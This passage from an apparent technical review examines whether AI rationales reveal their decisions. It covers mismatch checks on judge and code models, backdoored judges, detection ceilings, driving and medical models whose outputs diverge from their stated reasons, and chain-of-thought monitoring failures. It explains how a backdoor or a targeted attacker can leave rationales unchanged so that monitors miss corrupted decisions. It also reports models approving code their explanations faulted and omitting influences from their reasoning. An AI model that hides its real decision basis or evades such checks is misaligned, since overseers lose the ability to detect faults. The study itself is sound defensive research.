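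The entailment model appears to do slightly better, since it would flag 30% of wrong verdicts and 21% of right ones. Some of that advantage probably comes from errors, because the model classified 14% of the wrong-verdict rationales as implying the annotator's verdict, far more often than people did. If 1% of verdicts were wrong, only about 1.4% of the verdicts it flagged would actually be wrong.

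In this study, a verdict is "wrong" if it differs from one person's preference, and some of those preferences are matters of taste. But the rationales for wrong verdicts did cover less of what the human annotator had written, scoring 21–23% on an automatic measure of overlap in meaning, compared with 36–39% for right verdicts. The study found this difference by comparing the judge's reasons with the annotator's, which a mismatch check doesn't do.

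The code reviews have the same problem, though there a reference answer determines what counts as wrong. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o to judge each program, explain its answer and fix any fault. GPT-4o rejected 451 correct programs, but the checker labelled only 17 of its explanations on MBPP contradictory or unclear. Even if all 17 came from wrong rejections, the check would have caught fewer than 4% of the 451.

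The explanations for the other rejections supported the wrong answer. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that the five models gave for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% alleged a logic error, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A mismatch check isn't suited to catching such errors, because the explanation and the answer agree.

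### Contradictions without an attack

Rationales that contradict the decision do occur in ordinary use, and a mismatch check is well suited to catching them. When Jin and Chen asked models for an answer and an explanation, the checker labelled 24 of GPT-4o's explanations and 185 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's as contradictory or unclear across the three benchmarks. Each model reviewed more than 1,400 programs, so if the checker labelled an explanation for every program, the rates were about 2% and 13%. GPT-4o was also the checker, so its low count may partly reflect leniency towards its own writing.

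The models contradicted themselves in different directions:

| Reviewer | Contradictions | Rejected code that the explanation defended | Accepted code that the explanation faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

The last column shows cases where the reviewer describes a possible fault and then approves the program, much as the pump record contains a report of excess pressure followed by a decision to continue. This is the more worrying error when software acts on the answer alone, because a pipeline that reads only "yes" misses the warning a person would find in the explanation. The opposite error, where the reviewer defends the code in the explanation and then rejects it, is more likely to waste a developer's time by holding up the code.

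Gemini may have approved faulty code despite noticing the fault, or approved good code after describing a fault that wasn't there, so Jin and Chen's counts can't be read as detection rates for wrong answers.

Asking for a proposed fix as well as an explanation affected the models differently. The number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 24 to 39 for GPT-4o but fell from 185 to 128 for Gemini. On MBPP alone, the number rose from 60 to 89 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A longer response could make an existing conflict easier to find, but it might also introduce a new one.

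Asking a model to explain its decision so that someone can check the reasons may also change the decision. On HumanEval, a benchmark of Python functions, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of correct programs when it answered only yes or no, and 58.5% when it also had to explain. Its wrong approvals of faulty programs fell from 2.4% to zero, so it had become stricter in general, while Gemini's results hardly changed.

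In the PRIMEAPE tests, asking judges for rationales had a small average effect on their agreement with people. Agreement rose slightly when judges assessed all five criteria together and fell slightly when they assessed each one separately. A team that adds a rationale field to a working system should therefore measure the system's accuracy again, as well as how well the check works.

### Tests on planted backdoors

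*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried a joint mismatch check on backdoored judge models, which wrote feedback on a response and scored it from 1 to 5. When the trigger was present, the judges tended to give the top score regardless of the response's quality. For the check, Llama 3.1 70B read the feedback and the score and, guided by five worked examples in its prompt, answered whether they contradicted each other.

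The check flagged 26%, 66% and 43% of corrupted records for three kinds of trigger, but 77.5% of sound ones, so a flagged record was less likely to be corrupted than an unflagged one. Tong and colleagues concluded that the check couldn't identify the attack from the feedback and score alone.

However, the prompt printed in the paper has a flaw that may have reversed the results. Its instructions call for a "yes" if the feedback contradicts the score, but its worked examples answer "yes" for matching pairs and "no" for conflicting ones. If the checker followed the examples and the researchers counted "yes" as an alarm, the published figures are inverted, and the actual detection rates are about 74%, 34% and 58%, with a false alarm rate of 22.5%. The check would then be mediocre but not useless. The published figures don't show whether this happened, so they are weak evidence either for or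 against mismatch checks.

In one sample record, the feedback says that the response "lacks the depth of a score 5 response" but ends by stating that the overall score is 5. A checker will find that the feedback conflicts with the score if it weighs the criticism, but agrees with it if it relies on the last sentence. In a hidden-decision design, software would have to delete that sentence before the checker sees the feedback. The checker would then have to infer the exact score from the remaining text, and telling a 4 from a 5 is much harder than telling "stop" from "continue".

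*MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a GPT-5 consistency check detects backdoors that leave the reasoning sound and change only the answer. The check flagged about 49% of corrupted responses on average, ranging from 6% to 80% depending on the dataset. It also flagged about 39% of sound responses.

### Right decisions after faulty reasoning

A checker that detected mismatches perfectly would still raise some false alarms, because a model can reason to a wrong conclusion and then give the right answer. This happened in about a third of the mismatched responses at the end of Jia and colleagues' training run, so about a third of the checker's alarms on that run's responses would be for correct decisions.

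When a check flags a correct decision because the rationale implies a different one, whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the check. The alarm wastes the time of someone looking for wrong decisions, but it may be useful to someone auditing how a system reasons, since a system that reaches right answers after faulty reasoning may not do so reliably. In either case, software shouldn't automatically replace the decision with the one the rationale implies, because that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

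The stated reason for a correct decision can also be wrong. When GPT-4o correctly rejected faulty programs from HumanEval, its explanation gave the right symptom, such as incorrect output, in 98% of cases but the right type of bug in only 59%. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a program that counts digits had a wrong value in the condition that ends its loop. The reviewer correctly reported that the loop stopped too early but described the fault as missing logic.

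A mismatch check should pass that review, because missing logic would also be a reason to reject the program. A checker that judged correctness might flag the review, even though the decision was right. Telling the checker not to judge correctness therefore prevents some false alarms, but it also lets a misleading diagnosis reach the developer who has to repair the code.

Checking whether a decision is right requires evidence from outside the text. Jin and Chen obtained this evidence for code by running the programs. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. If the original failed and the fix passed, the rejection stood. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, the software changed the rejection to an acceptance. If both failed,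 the reviewer could try again up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, the share of correct programs wrongly rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. However, most models accepted slightly more faulty programs. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, the share of faulty programs accepted rose from zero to 1.8%. The method also used the benchmarks' own tests, whereas many real projects have few tests or none. Outside software, trying out a decision may be impossible or dangerous. For example, testing "continue operation" could mean running a pump above its pressure limit.

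## How much a rationale reveals about the decision

Some of the mistakes in these tests were the checkers' own, and better checkers would make fewer of them. But no checker, whatever model or method it uses, can find a difference that isn't present in what it reads.

### The ceiling on any check

Flagging records at random would, on average, pick out the same share of corrupted records as sound ones, so a check is useful only to the extent that its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate.

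*Total variation distance* measures how different the two piles are. Take any property that a record might have, however complicated, and compare how common it is in each pile. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any property can produce. It is 0 if the piles have exactly the same mix of records and 1 if no record in one pile could appear in the other. "The check flags this record" is itself such a property, so the difference between its two rates can't be larger than the distance:

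detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ total variation distance

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, apply this standard result to the checks that AI agents write for their own programs. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software for detecting AI-written essays. In one of Garland's examples, the distance between AI text and the writing of the student who most resembles it is 0.05. If the university limits that student's chance of being falsely accused to 1%, the software can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays.

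The distance between corrupted and sound records depends on which parts of the record the check reads. Suppose a fault changes decisions but leaves the rationales alone, and affects records regardless of their rationales. Both groups then contain the same mix of rationales, so the distance is zero for a check that reads only the rationale. Such a check might flag 30% of the corrupted records, but on average it would also flag 30% of the sound ones, and a more capable reader would do no better. Giving the check more of the record can raise the best possible detection performance and never lowers it.

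Testing one check gives only a lower bound on how well the best possible check could do. With equal numbers of sound and corrupted records, the best possible classifier is right in (1 + distance) / 2 of cases. A classifier with 80% accuracy therefore shows that the distance is at least 0.6, but as Garland points out, a poor classifier can be much less accurate than the data allow.

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote programs that compiled a daily report from several apps, along with checks meant to detect problems. When the researchers changed how the apps behaved, the checks missed 95% of the resulting failures. The researchers then told Codex that only its checks would call it back for repairs. The checks in its next set of programs missed no failures, so the earlier misses came from poor checks and not from a low limit on what checks could detect. The new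 checks also raised alarms in 9% of the cases where a program still worked after a change.

### Decisions flipped at random

A check that reads the rationale and the decision together has more to work with. Suppose the decision is either "yes" or "no", and a fault swaps one for the other at random, without touching the rationale. Let p(e) be the share of sound records that have rationale e, and p(yes|e) the share of those records with the decision "yes". After the swap, the records that had "yes" have "no", and vice versa. For this rationale, the share with "yes" therefore differs between the two piles by |p(yes|e) − p(no|e)|, which is the same as |2p(yes|e) − 1|. Weighting each rationale by how common it is gives the total variation distance:

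ceiling = sum over all rationales e of p(e) × |2p(yes|e) − 1|

If a rationale always accompanies the same decision, every swapped decision stands out. If it accompanies each of two decisions half the time, it doesn't help detect swaps, because a swapped record looks exactly like a sound one.

The pump's rationales show both extremes. Take 1,000 invented sound records, half with each rationale:

| Rationale | Sound records | Same records with decisions swapped | Contribution to the ceiling |
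|---|---|---|---|
| "Pressure exceeds the limit." | 500 stop | 500 continue | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| "Pressure read at the outlet gauge and compared with the limit." | 250 stop, 250 continue | 250 continue, 250 stop | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

A check's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 50 percentage points. A check can reach this limit by flagging "continue" wherever the rationale reports excess pressure, which catches half of the swaps with no false alarms. If it also flags every record with the silent rationale, it catches all the swaps, but its false alarm rate rises to 50%, so the difference stays the same.

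The ceiling can be high even when the rationales are uninformative. If 90% of the pumps with the silent rationale continued, that rationale's term would be |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8, although a reader would learn no more from its wording than before. A check could exploit this by flagging every "stop" because stops are unusual, but it would never catch a pump that should have stopped and didn't.

The formula assumes that swaps occur at random, but an attacker can choose which records to alter. If every swap is in a record with the silent rationale, the check for excess pressure beside "continue" catches none of them. The defender could catch them all by flagging every silent rationale, but half of the uncorrupted records have one too. If one record in 1,000 is corrupted, that means about 500 false alarms for each swap caught.

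Garland calculates the same trade-off for essays. If 10% of students write in a style within 0.05 of AI text, a detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must wrongly flag at least 75% of those students, or 7.5% of all students. Sound records are likewise at risk of being wrongly flagged when their rationales don't reveal the decision.

### Rationales from a driving model

Real rationales fall between the two pump examples. Feng and colleagues measured how much rationales reveal about the decision in ordinary driving, with no attack. They used Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, which plans a car's path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short rationale. Across 1,181 recorded clips, 24.5% of its plans ended with the car stopped.

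The researchers then gave each rationale to a language model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and asked it whether the car would stop. The model received only that sentence, without the camera images, the planned path, the car's speed or a map. A checker in the hidden-decision design has the same task.

The reader was right for 84.3% of clips. Always guessing "continues" would have been right for 75.5%, so reading the rationale added less than nine percentage points. Overall accuracy understates the reader's value, because that guess identifies no stops, while the reader identified 84.1% of the stopping plans and 84.4% of the others.

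Alpamayo's rationales are repetitive. Only 258 distinct sentences cover the 1,181 clips, and 23 of those sentences appear with both stopping and continuing plans. These 23 account for 436 clips, or 36.9%. The most common sentence, about keeping a distance from the vehicle directly ahead, appears in 245 clips. The planned forward movement in those clips ranges from 10 to 208 metres, or from a crawl to motorway speed.

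Feng and colleagues interpret the 36.9% as a measure of how much of the plan the rationale leaves open. It isn't an error rate, because a car waiting at a red light may set off when the light changes. All 19 continuing plans with the rationale "Stop for the red traffic light" started from rest. The figure also counts every clip whose rationale appears elsewhere with the opposite outcome, even if only one clip in fifty is the exception.

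Some of what the rationale reveals about the decision can also be inferred from the car's initial speed. When the researchers compared stopping plans with continuing ones, the reader gave the stopping plan the higher probability of stopping in about 88% of pairs. Ranking the same pairs by initial speed alone was right in 82%. A check that used both might do better than either, but the study didn't test one.

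### From accuracy to alarms

Feng and colleagues' counts are enough to estimate how well a mismatch check would detect swapped outcomes, although they did not swap any in this part of the study. Suppose the check flags every case where the recorded outcome differs from the reader's prediction. As with the swapped verdicts, the false alarm rate is then the reader's error rate, 15.7%, and the detection rate for random swaps between "stops" and "continues" is the reader's accuracy, 84.3%.

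The difference between these rates is about 69 percentage points, so the ceiling for these clips is at least 0.69. It is at most 0.96, because each of the 23 sentences with mixed outcomes has at least one clip that even the best reader would get wrong. The ceiling for Alpamayo's driving in general is probably noticeably lower, because most of the other sentences appear in only a few clips, and more driving would give them more chances to appear with both outcomes.

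A check could get about three-quarters of the 69 points without reading the rationale. If it flagged every "stops" record, it would catch 75.5% of random swaps with a false alarm rate of 24.5%, a difference of 51 points. But it would miss every car that should have stopped and was going to continue, which is usually the more dangerous error. Separating the reader's alarms by direction shows how well it detects each kind of error. The third column gives the number of clips the reader would flag if all 1,181 records were sound, and the fourth gives the number if all were swapped.

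| Reader's prediction | Recorded outcome | Flagged if sound | Flagged if swapped | Genuine share of alarms with one swap in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Continues | 139 | 243 | 0.2% |
| Continues | Stops | 46 | 753 | 1.6% |
| Both kinds of alarm | | 185 | 996 | 0.5% |

If one record in 1,000 were corrupted, the check would flag about 8 of the 10 corrupted records in every 10,000, along with about 1,565 sound ones, so only about 0.5% of its alarms would be genuine. Alarms about a missed stop would be the least reliable. Roughly one in 570 would be genuine, because the reader often predicted a stop that Alpamayo's plan did not include.

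At this base rate, sound records outnumber corrupted ones by 999 to 1. For an alarm to have an even chance of being correct, the rationale would normally have to appear with the opposite decision 999 times as often as with the recorded one. When the reader predicted "continues", the ratio was about 16 to 1 (753 clips to 46). Some individual sentences may be far more reliable, but even the most common one appears in only 245 clips, so this dataset is too small to establish a ratio of 999 to 1 for any of them.

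An attacker who can run the same reader could target only the 185 plans it gets wrong, and the check would catch none of those swaps. In 46 of these plans, the car stops but the reader predicted it would continue. Changing the outcome to "continues" would make the record match that prediction.

These estimates also treat the plan as a yes-or-no decision, but a driving plan includes steering and speed as well. Replacing a slow approach to the vehicle ahead with a fast one could be dangerous, yet the check would not flag it because the outcome would still be "continues".

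### Why the action can change while the text stays the same

Alpamayo produces its rationale and its path from the same internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The rationale is made of separate words, so many slightly different states lead to the same rationale. The path can vary continuously, so a small change in the state can move it without changing the rationale.

Feng and colleagues tested how closely the rationale and the decision are connected. For each of 200 clips, they found the direction of change in the model's internal state that moves the planned path most. They also found the direction that most affects the probability of the original words, and the one that most affects those words' lead over the nearest alternatives. They then measured how much of the first direction lies along the other two. An overlap of 100% would mean that the change that moves the path most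 also strongly affects the text. The average overlap was 1.87% for Alpamayo and 5.28% for InstructVLA, a model that controls a robot arm.

These percentages should be compared with chance, because almost any two directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In Alpamayo, random directions had an average overlap of 0.98% with the text directions. The action direction overlaps about twice as much, but the overlap is still tiny.

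The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the internal state directly. They removed the small text component from the action direction, then moved the state by equal amounts along this direction and along the text directions. In Alpamayo, changes along the action direction moved the path 44 to 48 times as far as changes along the text directions, which altered the word probabilities about 270 times as much. The separation was weaker in InstructVLA, where the action direction moved the arm's planned actions about five times as far as the text directions did. Even the largest changes in Alpamayo moved the path by only 14 centimetres on average, so this experiment alone doesn't show that a plan can go from stopping to continuing.

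Feng and colleagues altered the digital images given to Alpamayo. In 52.6% of 154 scenes, its previously safe planned path now collided with a recorded road user, while the rationale stayed word for word the same. They used open-loop scoring, in which the other traffic follows its recorded course and can't react. In those scenes, a check that reads only the rationale can't distinguish the safe plan from the colliding one.

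The text can also change without a matching change in the path. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo on text instructions containing the kind of errors that speech recognition or faulty text processing might introduce. They divided each rationale into the object that mattered, its relation to the car, the risk it posed and the planned response, and measured how much each part changed. In both versions, changes in the rationale correlated only weakly with changes in the path. Some rationales changed a lot while the path hardly changed, and the reverse also happened.

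The parts of the rationale, by contrast, tended to change together. The explanation would therefore often be coherent, with the risk and the response matching the object, but a reader could infer little from that coherence about what the car was about to do.

A weak correlation between changes in the rationale and changes in the action means that a change in the rationale is a poor sign that the action has changed. It doesn't prove that the rationale and the plan conflict. If the rationale changes from avoiding a pedestrian to avoiding a cyclist, the right response may still be to brake. The correlation also doesn't settle whether the rationale influences the path, which would require an experiment that edits the rationale directly.

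### Explanations that highlight the input

A classifier that explains its predictions by highlighting parts of the input might mark the few beats in a heart recording that led it to report an abnormality. An auditor could treat stable highlighting as a sign that the prediction is sound. In their time-series study, Wang and colleagues tested whether that inference is safe.

They altered recordings slightly to move the prediction to a randomly chosen wrong class, and measured how often this worked. To measure how well the highlighting matched a reference region, they used the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 on which higher values mean a closer match. These results are for TimeX++, one of the three explanation methods they tested:

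| Dataset | Alteration | Moved to the chosen wrong class | Match with the reference region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | Random noise | 1.4% | 0.786 |
| Synthetic signals | Aimed at the prediction only | 84.6% | 0.258 |
| Synthetic signals | Aimed at both prediction and explanation | 84.8% | 0.845 |
| Heart recordings | Random noise | 9.3% | 0.636 |
| Heart recordings | Aimed at the prediction only | 94.6% | 0.639 |
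| Heart recordings | Aimed at both prediction and explanation | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On the synthetic signals, an auditor watching the highlighting would have had a good chance of noticing the alteration aimed only at the prediction, because the match fell sharply. When the alteration was aimed at both the prediction and the highlighting, the match was better than under random noise. An auditor who trusted stable highlighting would therefore have been more suspicious of the noise, even though it hardly ever produced the chosen wrong prediction.

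On the heart recordings, the highlighting was a poor warning sign even when nobody tried to preserve it. On average, it matched the original highlighting almost as closely after the alteration that changed nearly every prediction as it did after random noise. These are averages, not detection rates, so checking individual recordings might still reveal differences.

An auditor often has no independently marked reference region and can only compare the highlighting with an earlier explanation. Wang and colleagues tested this comparison, using the explanation of the unaltered input as the reference. On body-sensor recordings of physical activity, they moved 61.4% of predictions to the chosen class with a match of 0.876. On brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset, the match was higher, at 0.912, but only 19.9% of predictions moved to the chosen class. That score is much weaker evidence because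 it may mostly describe recordings whose prediction never changed.

The problem affects images as well as signals recorded over time. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) showed that a backdoored image classifier can change its prediction while its explanation still highlights the original regions.

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and the explanation method. Their approach works directly only on methods that let the attacker calculate how small input changes affect the explanation. A bug or a faulty sensor would not be tuned to preserve the highlighting, so a sudden change in it could still be worth investigating as a sign of an accidental fault, if tests on the system show that such faults disturb the highlighting.

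## Changing the input or the rationale to see what the decision depends on

A counterfactual probe involves running the system again with one thing changed, so the finished record is not enough. It requires access to the system and a prediction, made in advance, of how the change should affect the decision.

### Three probes on the pump record

Suppose the inspection model has the backdoor described earlier, which makes it return "continue operation" for every pump at a site with a particular code. The pressure is 9.1 bar and the limit is 8.0. An engineer could try three changes:

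| Version of the record | Sound system | System with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Stop | Continue |
| Relevant fact changed: pressure lowered to 5 bar | Continue | Continue |
| Irrelevant fact changed: different site code | Stop | Stop |
| Rationale edited: "exceeds the limit" becomes "is within the limit" | Continue, if the decision uses the rationale | Continue |

Changing a relevant fact should change the decision. At 5 bar the pump is below its limit, so a sound system switches from "stop" to "continue". The backdoored system also correctly gives "continue" at 5 bar, but it gave the same answer at 9.1 bar, and the lack of change is the warning sign. The engineer should predict what the new decision will be, not only that it will change, because a bug that reverses every decision would also respond to the pressure, but in the wrong direction.

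Changing an irrelevant fact should not change the decision. If both sites follow the same rules, the site code has no bearing on whether the pump is safe, so a switch from "continue" to "stop" when the code changes exposes the backdoor. Most irrelevant changes would not expose it, because they leave the trigger in place. If the engineer changes the inspector's name, for example, the decision is still wrong but the system looks stable.

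For the third probe, the engineer keeps the input fixed, edits the rationale and has the model decide from there. If the decision depends on the rationale, it should change. If a sound system stays at "stop", the model may be ignoring its rationale, or it may have correctly rejected the edited sentence because it conflicts with the pressure field. This edit reveals nothing about the backdoored system because it supports the decision that system already makes.

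### Editing the rationales of four driving models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the rationales of four driving models: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. Each model writes text about the scene and then plans a path that can draw on that text. The researchers kept the camera images and the car's recent motion fixed, put an edited text in place of the model's own, and had the model plan again. They made five edits:

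- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless characters of the same length.
- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the driving decision, so that "nudge right" becomes "nudge left".
- *Negate* uses a fixed template to state the opposite. Stopping for a pedestrian becomes a clear path with no need to stop.
- *Swap* inserts the decision sentence from another scene.

A path can shift slightly after any change of wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also tested a paraphrase that kept the meaning, and subtracted its effect scene by scene:

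paired effect = (distance from the original path after the edit) − (distance from the original path after the paraphrase)

If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the paired effect is 0.6 metres. A negative effect means the paraphrase moved the path further than the edit did. Each distance is an average over all points of the planned path.

To judge whether an effect was large, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's path moved. The table gives the paired effects as percentages of that distance. The tests used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from the PhysicalAI-AV dataset, each run three times.

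| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Path change with blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 0.5% | 8% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 0.8% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 m |

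Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording the original text. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three edits that changed the meaning. It has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 but was trained further with reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

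The largest of these three effects was less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the rationales are only weakly connected to the driving. That seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but the Alpamayo-1.5 result is harder to interpret. Blanking every camera is a drastic change, and the *mistake* edit still moved the end of the model's path about two metres further than the paraphrase did. The cameras still showed the real road, so a good driving model shouldn't fully follow a false sentence. The figures also give how far the end of the path moved but not in which direction, so they don't show whether the car did what the edited text said.

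### Removing the object that the model named

The researchers then changed the scene and let the models write new text. For example, if a rationale named a stopped truck as the reason for a manoeuvre, they erased the truck from every camera view and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

Removing an object from an image can leave clues behind, such as its shadow. Five people rated three removal tools on how realistic the edited images looked and how completely the object and its side effects were gone. The best tool averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers used the best tool but still had to discard some cases, such as those where the red glow of a tail light remained after the car was removed.

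None of the new rationales cited the missing object, but the new path did not always match the new rationale. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its rationale changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

They also compared stated and planned directions in unedited scenes. AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text had stated in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, neither better than chance. Some of the Alpamayo mismatches may come from the measure, since a path that moves slightly left on a road that bends right could still end on the right.

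In these counts, AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but the text edits showed that changing the text's meaning hardly moved the path. The text and the path probably both follow from the same scene and driving instructions. A check for left-right mismatches could therefore work fairly well for AutoVLA, with false alarms on about 7% of these DriveLM plans, even though the rationale does little to produce the plan. For Alpamayo-1.5, whose path responds more to the text, the same check would wrongly flag 54%.

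Robot controllers vary just as much in whether their reasoning affects their actions, so this has to be measured for each system. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) replaced the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot, with corrected text, gibberish or nothing. None of these changes detectably affected its success rate, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), correct reasoning raised another robot's success rate by 47.8 points when its instructions were wrong, and wrong reasoning lowered it by 20.8 points when the instructions were right. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) swapped only direction words such as "left" and "right" in a navigation model's reasoning, and concluded that reasoning written before the decision drives it.

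### Erasing the evidence from medical images

If a model reports a polyp in a medical image, its answer should change when the polyp is removed. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 219 images with lesions, including colonoscopies, chest X-rays and brain scans. Software filled in each lesion with plausible tissue. In a control version of each image, it filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

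Their main measure, which resembles the paired effect, is the share of erased images for which the model outputs "absent" or a request for a specialist, minus the same share for the control images. A model that always answers "present" scores 0, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing. A model that relies entirely on the lesion scores 1.

Nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They were right on 83–89% of the original lesion images, but still reported the lesion on 41–62% of the images from which it had been erased. Poor erasing explains only part of this. Specialists accepted 20 of the 36 erasures they reviewed, and on those 20 the models still reported the finding 43% of the time. None of the models reported a finding on a blank image, so they were using the picture, but often not the area where the lesion had been.

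Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced the whole X-ray with one that had the opposite label. On 2,548 yes-or-no questions, four systems kept about half of their correct answers after the swap, and another model answered "yes" regardless of the image. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), replacing the image while keeping the accompanying text lowered GPT-5's accuracy only from 0.83 to 0.82. Accuracy on unaltered cases would not have shown how much the models relied on the image.

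### When a stable answer is a bad sign

Rewording a question is an irrelevant change, so the answer should stay the same, and developers often take that stability as a sign of reliability. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested both rewording the question and a relevant change, removing the image. They used two medical models, MedGemma and LLaVA-Rad, and versions of each that they had trained to give consistent answers. The questions asked whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. Up to 98 came from the MIMIC-CXR dataset and up to 861 from PadChest.

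For PadChest, their counts give these results:

| Model | Answer changed under at least one paraphrase | Answer unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 81.7% | 42.9% |
| MedGemma, some layers trained for consistency | 43.6% | 71.8% |
| MedGemma, all layers trained for consistency | 23.8% | 78.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, trained for consistency | 25.4% | 64.9% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 1.5% | 99.3% |

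The model whose answers changed least under paraphrase also depended least on the X-ray. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the study reports a correlation of −0.89 between the share of answers that changed under paraphrase and the share that were both stable and unchanged without the image. Part of this correlation is built in, because an answer that changes under paraphrase can't count as stable. But the correlation calculated from the published counts is still about −0.83 when the second share includes every answer that stayed the same without the image, stable or not.

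An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since a yes-or-no answer will often stay the same by coincidence. The right answer was "yes" for 81% of the PadChest questions, which makes coincidence more likely and also means a model can often be right without using the image. For one version of MedGemma, 99.6% of the answers that stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the image was removed were correct. The models were also more confident in such answers than in those that used the image but varied with the wording, so a confidence threshold would have removed answers that used the image and kept ones that may not have.

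*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was trained only to answer paraphrases consistently and learned to give every question the same answer.

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents Trap on Text, a method for detecting backdoors whose trigger is in an image. It keeps the image, replaces every word of the question with random words, and queries the model again. A sound model should give a different and less confident answer to the nonsense question, so the method raises an alarm if the two answers share a phrase and the model's uncertainty about the words in its answer has hardly changed.

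The researchers tested two models, LLaVA and InternVL, on two sets of questions about images. They trained a backdoor into each model that made it refuse in fixed wording whenever an image contained the trigger. Without a defence, the backdoor worked on 91–100% of images with the trigger. With Trap on Text, it worked on at most 0.3%, and accuracy on normal images fell by no more than 0.01 percentage points, which suggests very few false alarms. When the wording of the refusal varied, 4–5% of the attacks still succeeded.

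These results are excellent, but the target was easy to detect. A refusal that ignores the question already looks out of place, while a decision-only failure does not. The pump's decision also has only two possible values, so a sound model might repeat "continue" in reply to nonsense by chance. Rong and colleagues did not test a backdoor that changes only a decision like this one.

### Influences that the rationale leaves out

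Probes can also show that a fact affected the decision when the rationale does not mention it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) studied this in thyroid diagnosis. A language model read a patient's details, reasoned step by step and chose among ten conditions. The researchers removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it.

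Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. The researchers assume that the model could be right at most 40% of the time without using that detail. The detail must then have influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers. The real share could be higher, because the model may have used the patient's sex in some cases it would have got right anyway.

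For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the average lower bound was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. These averages cover only patients for whom removing the detail lowered the success rate by more than eight percentage points. A second language model classified whether the reasoning used the detail or merely repeated it, and almost never labeled either detail as used. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 93–95% of the cases they checked.

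The omissions were just as severe in cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the correct diagnosis without reasoning. The common explanation that the model settles on an answer at once and writes the reasoning afterwards therefore does not work here. In a further test, the researchers added the omitted detail only after the model had reached an answer in its reasoning. For the patient's sex, this produced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning without being stated in it.

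The influence may be medically sound, since normal laboratory values can differ between men and women. The probe revealed a gap in the rationale, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether the fact should have mattered.

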